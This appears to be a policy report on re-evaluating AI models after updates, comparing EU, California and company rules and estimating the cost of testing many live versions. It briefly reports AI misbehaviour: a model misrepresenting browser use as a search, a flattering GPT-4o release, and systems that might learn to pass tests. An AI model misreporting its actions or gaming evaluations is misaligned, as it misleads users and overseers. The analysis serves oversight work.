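| Change | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Reassess only if it undermines the case for acceptable risk | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
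| Looser classifier | Reassess before release if the case depended on the stricter one | Unclear | Reassess if the safeguards report no longer applies |
| Post-training update | Reassess before release if the change in risk is material | Publish a report if the developer considers the change substantial | Reassess if capability rises unexpectedly |
| Customer's fine-tune | Almost never a duty for the customer; unclear for the developer | Almost never a duty for the customer | Assess when first offering fine-tuning, but not each job |

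A change to the system prompt is the easiest to overlook. The Code applies to models, not the systems built around them, although signatories recognise that they should consider the surrounding software where it foreseeably affects the risk. OpenAI's more conversational prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant would hardly have affected the risk of a biological attack, but a prompt telling an agent to work through the night without asking permission might well affect the risk of losing control of it. The Code gives no rule for telling such prompts apart, so the developer has to judge each one.

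It is harder to decide whether Anthropic's August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier required new tests. The change cut fallbacks by 85%. If nearly all of the fallbacks it prevented had been harmless questions, the protection against weapons might have been as good as before, and Anthropic's case for acceptable risk would still have held. If the new classifier also let dangerous questions through, Anthropic would have had to reassess the risk before releasing it. The 85% figure doesn't show which of these happened. In California, the answer depends on whether a classifier counts as part of the "model". A developer could reasonably argue that it hadn't modified the model, since Fable's weights didn't change.

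The Code is clearest about post-training updates because it mentions them by name. Even so, the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant probably would not have required a full assessment. It greatly reduced unacceptable answers about sexual content, but there is no sign that it made a catastrophe more likely.

Almost no rule requires anyone to test a model again after a customer fine-tunes it. The customer uses too little computation to count as a provider in the EU and hasn't trained a frontier model as California defines one. OpenAI's framework treats the decision to offer fine-tuning as a reason for a new assessment. This makes sense because OpenAI can then test what a determined customer could do to the model, though it can't predict what every ordinary customer will do to it by accident.

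### Medical software and cars

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles also deal with changing software, and both have found ways to avoid requiring a complete new approval for each update.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical software submit a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they will affect benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change that follows it without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. Suppose a company that sells software for finding strokes on brain scans expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from the new machines, provided the software still finds at least 92% of strokes in a test set never used for training.

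The AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. If the provider planned a change and documented it at the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification.

This approach would suit classifiers. Anthropic could have told a regulator in advance that it might loosen its biology classifier, as long as the new one still stopped 99% of a secret set of dangerous requests. Engineers would have known what they had to show, and could have released the change the same day. The approach would work less well for post-training. The stroke software has one intended use and a right answer for every scan, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. A list of pass marks can't cover behaviour that nobody has thought of. A plan could still set minimum scores for the known risks and require a full assessment if an update fell below any of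 them.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. Authorities first audit the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issue a certificate that lasts three years. For every update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle type, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended. The regulation also provides for an identification number for the software relevant to an approval. The manufacturer records which software each number covers before and after an update, with data for verifying that nobody has altered it.

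The register would be the most useful part to copy. AI developers usually identify only a snapshot of the weights, while a vehicle maker's number covers all the software that matters for an approved function. An equivalent for AI would cover the weights, system prompt, classifiers and router together. An AI register should also be easier to maintain, because developers run most of their versions on their own servers, while vehicle makers have to find out what is installed in customers' cars.

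The standard itself doesn't carry over from cars to chatbots. A car must stop within a certain distance, so an engineer can check whether it still meets the rule after a brake update, but nobody has agreed on how often a chatbot may give harmful advice. Car makers also update safety-critical software much less often than AI companies change their products. Still, general software guidance goes further than most AI rules in one respect. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) advises companies to put all code and configuration changes through defined phases with thorough testing. A system prompt is a form of configuration, so this advice covers changes to it.

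### Triggers for capability, drift and components

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace phrases like "material change" with three measurable triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
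| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose it within a fixed period |

Under this scheme, developers would have to disclose every change to a system prompt, but would have to run a full evaluation only if the change affected refusals or capabilities. That seems about right, since most prompt changes are harmless and logging them takes little work. The log would also have helped Claude Code's users in April 2026, when they couldn't tell which of several changes was causing their problems.

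The looser biology classifier would set off the component trigger and perhaps the capability trigger too. If the fixed set of safety prompts contained many harmless biology questions, the fall in blocked requests would look like a significant change in refusals, and Anthropic would have to run a full evaluation because its product answered more harmless questions. Harmless and dangerous requests in the set should therefore be scored separately.

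New weights aren't among the components that a developer would have to disclose, so it seems that a post-training update that stayed below the other two limits would require no disclosure. Adding weights and numerical precision to the list would close this gap.

### A waiting period after filing a hash

In the forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a more drastic rule. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint's weights, and for a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those of agents that work in groups or over long periods, take longer to find.

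The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints became substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt. Developers could keep training a checkpoint during the wait, since otherwise they would have a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

Several people have proposed waits for a different purpose, to stop AI from speeding up its own development too much. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for its own AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to 14. In the forecasting model they used, a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by only about four months and a 14-day wait by about one, because researchers would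 keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They present this as a weakness of the proposal, but it also suggests that a short wait for retesting would slow developers less than they might fear.

For version drift, the hash matters more than the wait, because an auditor who held the hash could later check whether the released weights were the ones the developer had tested. But the hash covers only the weights. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, argues that publishing only the running weights of the social network X's recommendation engine wouldn't have established which system had been released. Similarly, an AI developer could file the hash, wait 90 days and then loosen a classifier without breaking the rule. Filing hashes of the system prompt, classifiers and routing software as well would deal with this, if the wait applied only to the weights.

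Who gets the model first also matters. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays its own development and internal use. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, describes a variant from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which the waiting period starts only when the public gets the model. Patel argues that a developer that doesn't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. Under this variant, outsiders could test the same version the company was waiting to use, but the public would have it before any waiting period had ended.

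### Cost, gaming and delayed fixes

Developers can object that retesting takes too long. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Code's view that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. If a developer updated each of nine live versions monthly, and every update kept a team busy for 20 business days, it would need between eight and nine teams working all year.

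Nobody has proposed a full evaluation for every change, though the argument above would be a strong one against it. Abraham and Bucknall would require one only for large shifts, and the Code lets developers reuse whatever still applies. Setting the limit is harder. Suppose a full evaluation is triggered when the refusal rate on 500 prompts moves by at least three percentage points. If the true rate stays at 95%, two independent tests will differ by that much about 3% of the time. With nine versions, each updated monthly, the developer would run about three unnecessary evaluations a year. It would also miss a real fall of three points about half the time. Repeating the quick test before starting a full evaluation would remove most of the false alarms.

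Companies may also learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could optimise for a fixed set of prompts while their models changed in other ways. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but admit that this would only reduce the problem. A developer could also divide one big change into several small ones that each stay below the limit. The best defence is to compare every update with the last version that had a full evaluation, as the Code in effect does. The waiting period similarly compares capabilities with the last model that completed its wait. But filing a hash takes almost no effort, so a developer could file hashes for hundreds of checkpoints and test only a few of them properly. The auditor would have to see test results for the checkpoint that the developer used.

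The most serious objection to retesting is that it delays repairs. In the abstract for QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), two Netflix employees argue that a blanket freeze on software releases delays bug fixes and security patches. When the freeze ends, the backlog of changes goes out all at once. At an AI company, that would make faults harder to trace.

Suppose a developer has retrained a model to fix a dangerous flaw, but a rule like this one, extended to public releases, imposes a 10-day wait. Users would be exposed to the flaw for 10 days. A temporary filter that stopped 80% of the harm after the first two days would reduce this to the equivalent of 3.6 days of full exposure. With a 90-day wait, the equivalent would be 19.6 days even with the filter, which is hard to justify for a small and well-understood repair.

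An emergency route would remedy both problems. The waiting-period proposal includes a narrow one. The auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision. Software companies have more experience with emergency routes. In *How to fix a bug in a fix*, Silvanovich (2026) describes how large vendors keep separate systems that can deliver a few urgent repairs much faster than their normal process, and urges other companies to plan for this before they need it. An AI developer could likewise run a short set of tests before releasing an urgent fix and the full set afterwards, with a deadline for withdrawing the fix if it failed.

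Rules should also exempt a rollback to a version that has already passed its tests, as long as its safeguards are at least as strict as when it passed. A 10-day wait before the April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o would have kept the flattering version in service more than twice as long as it was.

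## How can many live versions be evaluated at a bearable cost?

A developer can keep the cost down by testing a few versions in full and giving the others a short set of prompts that shows whether they behave differently. This works best for tests of single answers and saves much less on tests of agents. No short test can rule out rare failures.

### What a full evaluation costs

A demanding test now often costs thousands of dollars to run on one model. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $14,000 per model. Failed attempts took 62% of the money. Tests of dangerous capabilities also consist of long, hard tasks, so they may well cost as much. At that price, running one such test on 24 versions would cost about $335,000.

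A single run is often not enough to evaluate an agent. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an agent's score can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight of eight runs. One comparison of nine models on nine agent tests cost about $40,000, and repeating it eight times would have cost about $320,000. Cutting runs short saves money but can make a model look less capable than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that benchmarking is getting more expensive overall even though AI models are getting cheaper to run, probably because people want better models, which are larger and reason for longer.

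Expert labour is expensive too. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that it cost at least $500,000 to write and check the questions for GDPval, OpenAI's test of workplace tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 experts to get human scores on just eight AI research problems, and they cost about 30 times as much per attempt as the best model. A developer can spread these costs by reusing the questions and human scores for every version. But it can't reuse the results of trials in which people use the model for a task, like those Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.2, because each trial measures how much one particular version helps.

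Outside testers are also short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share one connection with a cap on requests. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch, according to miclchen, and the evaluation company Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Even at three working days each, testing 24 versions would take more than three months. By then, a developer that updates its models monthly would have replaced most of them.

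### Two full tests and 22 short ones

A developer with 24 live versions, for example, could first list each one with its weights, system prompt, classifiers, tools, host and share of traffic. It could then group the versions it expects to behave alike.

Names are a poor guide to which versions can be grouped for evaluation. On *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.7 and GPT-5.6 Terra 80.1, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 35.7. Shared weights are a better starting point and may be enough for tests of dangerous capabilities. For tests of refusals, though, a version with a different system prompt or classifier may need a separate group.

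In the simplest case, 14 versions use the July weights, 10 use the August weights, and the other differences are small. The developer tests one version from each group in full. The most widely used version is the natural choice when testing for everyday harms, but tests for dangerous capabilities should use the version with the fewest safeguards, even if hardly anyone uses it. The other 22 versions get a short regression suite, a set of prompts that checks whether behaviour has become worse. The full test should include the same prompts so that the developer can compare results within each group.

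If a full test costs 200 units and a short one costs 5, the totals are

24 × 200 = 4,800 units for testing everything in full

(2 × 200) + (22 × 5) = 510 units for the mixed approach

The mixed approach costs 89% less. If each unit cost $70, a full test would cost about as much as *AutoformBench*, and the mixed approach would cost roughly $36,000 instead of $336,000.

When a version's results differ from those of its group by more than chance would explain, the developer runs a full test on it. If each short suite has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about one of the 22 versions will get an unnecessary full test in each round, which uses 200 units. Repeating the short suite before running a full test uses only 5 units and prevents nearly all of these unnecessary tests. If a difference is confirmed, the developer should also break up the group. For example, if a version with a new system prompt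 starts answering dangerous questions, every other version with that prompt needs a closer look. Even if 21 of the 22 versions needed full tests, the total would be 4,710 units, slightly less than testing everything in full from the start.

In each round, the developer should also run a full test on one of the 22 versions, chosen at random, because a short suite misses faults it doesn't test for. This adds 200 units. The full test has only a one in 22 chance per round of finding a fault confined to a single version, but over three rounds it has a 68% chance of finding a fault shared by seven versions.

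The savings are smaller for agent tests. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computation for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. The best general method for agent tests reduces computation by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. With a factor of 3.5, a short agent test would take 57 units instead of 5, and the total would be about 1,660 units. With a factor of 2, the total would be 2,600.

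A shortened test can also preserve a ranking of models more easily than it can detect a decline in safety. Two models could keep their places while both became more willing to explain how to make a nerve agent. A developer should therefore check a shortened test against versions with known faults before relying on it.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a version gives no harmful answers to the 300 prompts in a short suite. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 prompts per version. If costs rose in proportion, each short test would cost 50 units and the whole round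 1,500.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the suite and assumes the suite's prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten requests, each worded in 30 ways, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

Combining the results from all 22 versions doesn't solve the problem. No failures in 6,600 prompts would mean the average failure rate was probably below 0.05%. But the average would be about 0.05% if one version failed 1% of the time and the other 21 never failed.

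A short suite would be more useful if the developer knew which prompts an update was likely to affect. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong. They studied six updates to small open models on six tests of knowledge, maths and programming.

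Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new version's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities the two versions gave the same text. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparing the two versions helped more often with harder maths and code. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely helped. On one multiple-choice test, confidence reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 when they considered only questions the old version had answered correctly. Without an answer key to identify those questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing.

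They also tried sending the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk back to the old version. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three examples they describe, by 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old version's own mistakes cancelled out most or all of the benefit.

Sheng and Lu did not study refusals, which might be easier to predict. Until somebody shows that they are, a short suite should include randomly chosen prompts as well as those the model seems most likely to fail. It makes sense to keep some prompts fixed, so that results are comparable over time, and replace the rest each round.

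### Replaying real conversations

Developers already have a large supply of realistic prompts in their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tests a new model on them. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's last answer. The new model then writes its own answer, and an AI grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools. Setting up the system takes work, but testing another version on the same conversations mostly takes computing time.

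Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report results for about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a problem actually occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. In 13 cases, the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7.

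For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each problem would be as common as it was with the previous model. But for problems whose rates changed a lot, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases, so it is still useful for regression testing, which is meant to find large changes.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its behaviour in ChatGPT. They concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live service, and that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst forecast would have been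 off by a factor of only about 2.5.

Misbehaviour rates also often varied more during a single model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes in system prompts and in what people asked may explain some of this. A developer that measures a rate only at launch can't assume it will hold a few months later, even if the weights stay the same.

The main study left out the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and conversations with attached files, so it covers only some of OpenAI's live versions. OpenAI says the method can't measure problems that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service with 5 million conversations a day, a problem just below that limit could occur about 25 times a day even if each conversation had only one message.

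The method may be especially valuable for agents, because their tests are hard to shorten. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions and had another AI model imitate the tools, because letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm the test was meant to detect. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing would produce. Without access to these, the judge was fooled 11.6% of the time.

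Outsiders can run a rougher version of the test. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That could be accurate enough to compare several versions through an API and decide which need closer study.

### Tests on the live service and by customers

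Simulations can miss faults in the live service, so a developer also needs to test the service itself. Sending a 300-prompt suite to each of 24 versions every day would take 7,200 daily requests, which is few for a service with millions of conversations. After a release, OpenAI applies the graders from its simulations to real conversations, which shows whether its forecasts were right.

Customers can test for problems that a developer would never think of. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down what their product needs from a model, test each requirement separately and adopt an update only if it passes. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every piece of structured data correctly and produce no security violations.

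They tried this with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for logging users in stayed reliable, but tasks that required a strict data format often went wrong. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and another put the requested data inside an extra layer of labels. Both mistakes could break a customer's software but might barely change a general benchmark score.

The trial was small, and Chishti and colleagues ran it by hand through Claude's web interface, where they could not keep the version constant. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but the difference could also have been chance.

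Randomness is a problem for any strict release gate. If a model has a 99.9% chance of formatting each answer correctly, it will still fail about 10% of the time at a gate that requires 100 correct answers out of 100. Customers can run each prompt several times and allow for a small error rate, or have ordinary software check the format of every answer. Customers who use a moving alias can't use a gate to block an update. They can only use it to detect problems after the model has changed.

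### Evaluators inside the company

Neither customers nor outside researchers can see a developer's full list of versions, but evaluators who work inside the company might. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says it wants evaluators to know as much about a company's systems as the company itself does. METR will publish its risk assessments, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

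Six people can't test 24 versions in full, but they could check whether the company's list is complete and whether its groups make sense. They could also pick the version for the random full test, so the company couldn't choose one it expected to do well. With access to the live servers' records, they could confirm that customers were getting the version described in a system card.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are particularly important when versions change often, because without them a new team can't tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the testers.

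### Certifying a snapshot, a range or a process

Someone who buys an AI product has no time to read 24 sets of results and may prefer a certificate. An independent body could certify three different things:

| What it certifies | What a user would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot with its prompt, classifiers and settings | This exact version passed these tests | The certificate expires with the first change |
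| A range of permitted changes | Any version within the range should still meet the standard | The limits may not cover the behaviour that changes |
| The developer's process | The developer lists, tests and monitors its versions properly | A good process can still produce a bad version |

A certified snapshot would suit a hospital that pins one version and changes it once a year, but it would be of little use to someone using a chat app, because the app's model might change before the certificate was issued.

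Approving a range of changes in advance suits frequent updates better, and medical regulators already do this for some software. But permitted changes can combine. If ten components each have two approved settings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. Testing each change separately would miss problems that appear only when two changes occur together, such as a more obedient model and an instruction in the system prompt never to refuse. Six carefully chosen versions are enough to include every possible pair of settings from different components, but testing only those six could still miss problems that require three particular settings.

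METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to an assessment of developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk that AI agents would act against the interests of the companies using them internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. A report like this can show whether a company's safeguards are sound, but not whether the current version of its chatbot will encourage a user's delusions.

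A certified range with a named reference version would probably be the most informative option for most users, as long as someone also checked the developer's process. Users could then see which version the certifier had tested and how far the current one was allowed to differ from it. Fully testing each new set of weights for dangerous capabilities would still be worth the cost.

### Models that learn during use

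All these methods assume that a version stays the same long enough to be tested. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, explain why this may stop being true. Many AI systems already adapt within a conversation, and some store memories that affect later ones. If those memories count as part of the served system, each user who has them already has their own version. Researchers are also working on systems whose weights change during use.

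If a document stored in a model's memory causes harm, the company can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove an unwanted behavior from the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (January 2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. People with good reasons for asking often object when it refuses to discuss a security flaw, so it gradually learns to refuse less. Its original refusal score no longer applies, even though nobody has attacked it. The article describes this kind of learning as still some way off for leading models.

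If a million users each had a version that changed daily, the developer would have 365 million versions a year. It could test a random sample, but even if all 300 versions in a sample passed, about 1% of the versions in use that day could still be faulty, affecting 10,000 users. The result would also be out of date the next day. Testers would need access to users' private memories, unless the developer ran the tests automatically on its own servers.

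Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest studying how such systems change. Before release, a developer would run many copies through long series of simulated conversations. It would pause the learning at intervals to test each copy, because a system that keeps learning during a test might learn to pass it. With 100 simulated users and five short tests each, the testing would total 2,500 units at the rates given earlier, not counting the conversations. The developer could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts which real users' versions are likely to become unsafe.

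Tiny differences between two conversations may grow into large differences in behaviour, which would make the predictions fail for the same reason that long-range weather forecasts do. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns, and the simulated users might never trigger the harmful one. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a set of harmless simulations can't rule out either problem, though they don't claim that AI systems will behave this way.

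Developers could make live versions easier to evaluate by limiting what a system can learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a maximum distance from the tested version and requiring a new evaluation when a system exceeds it. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose automatic controls that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. Reversing learning might make an assistant forget some of what it had learned about a user's work, but it would return the assistant to a tested state.
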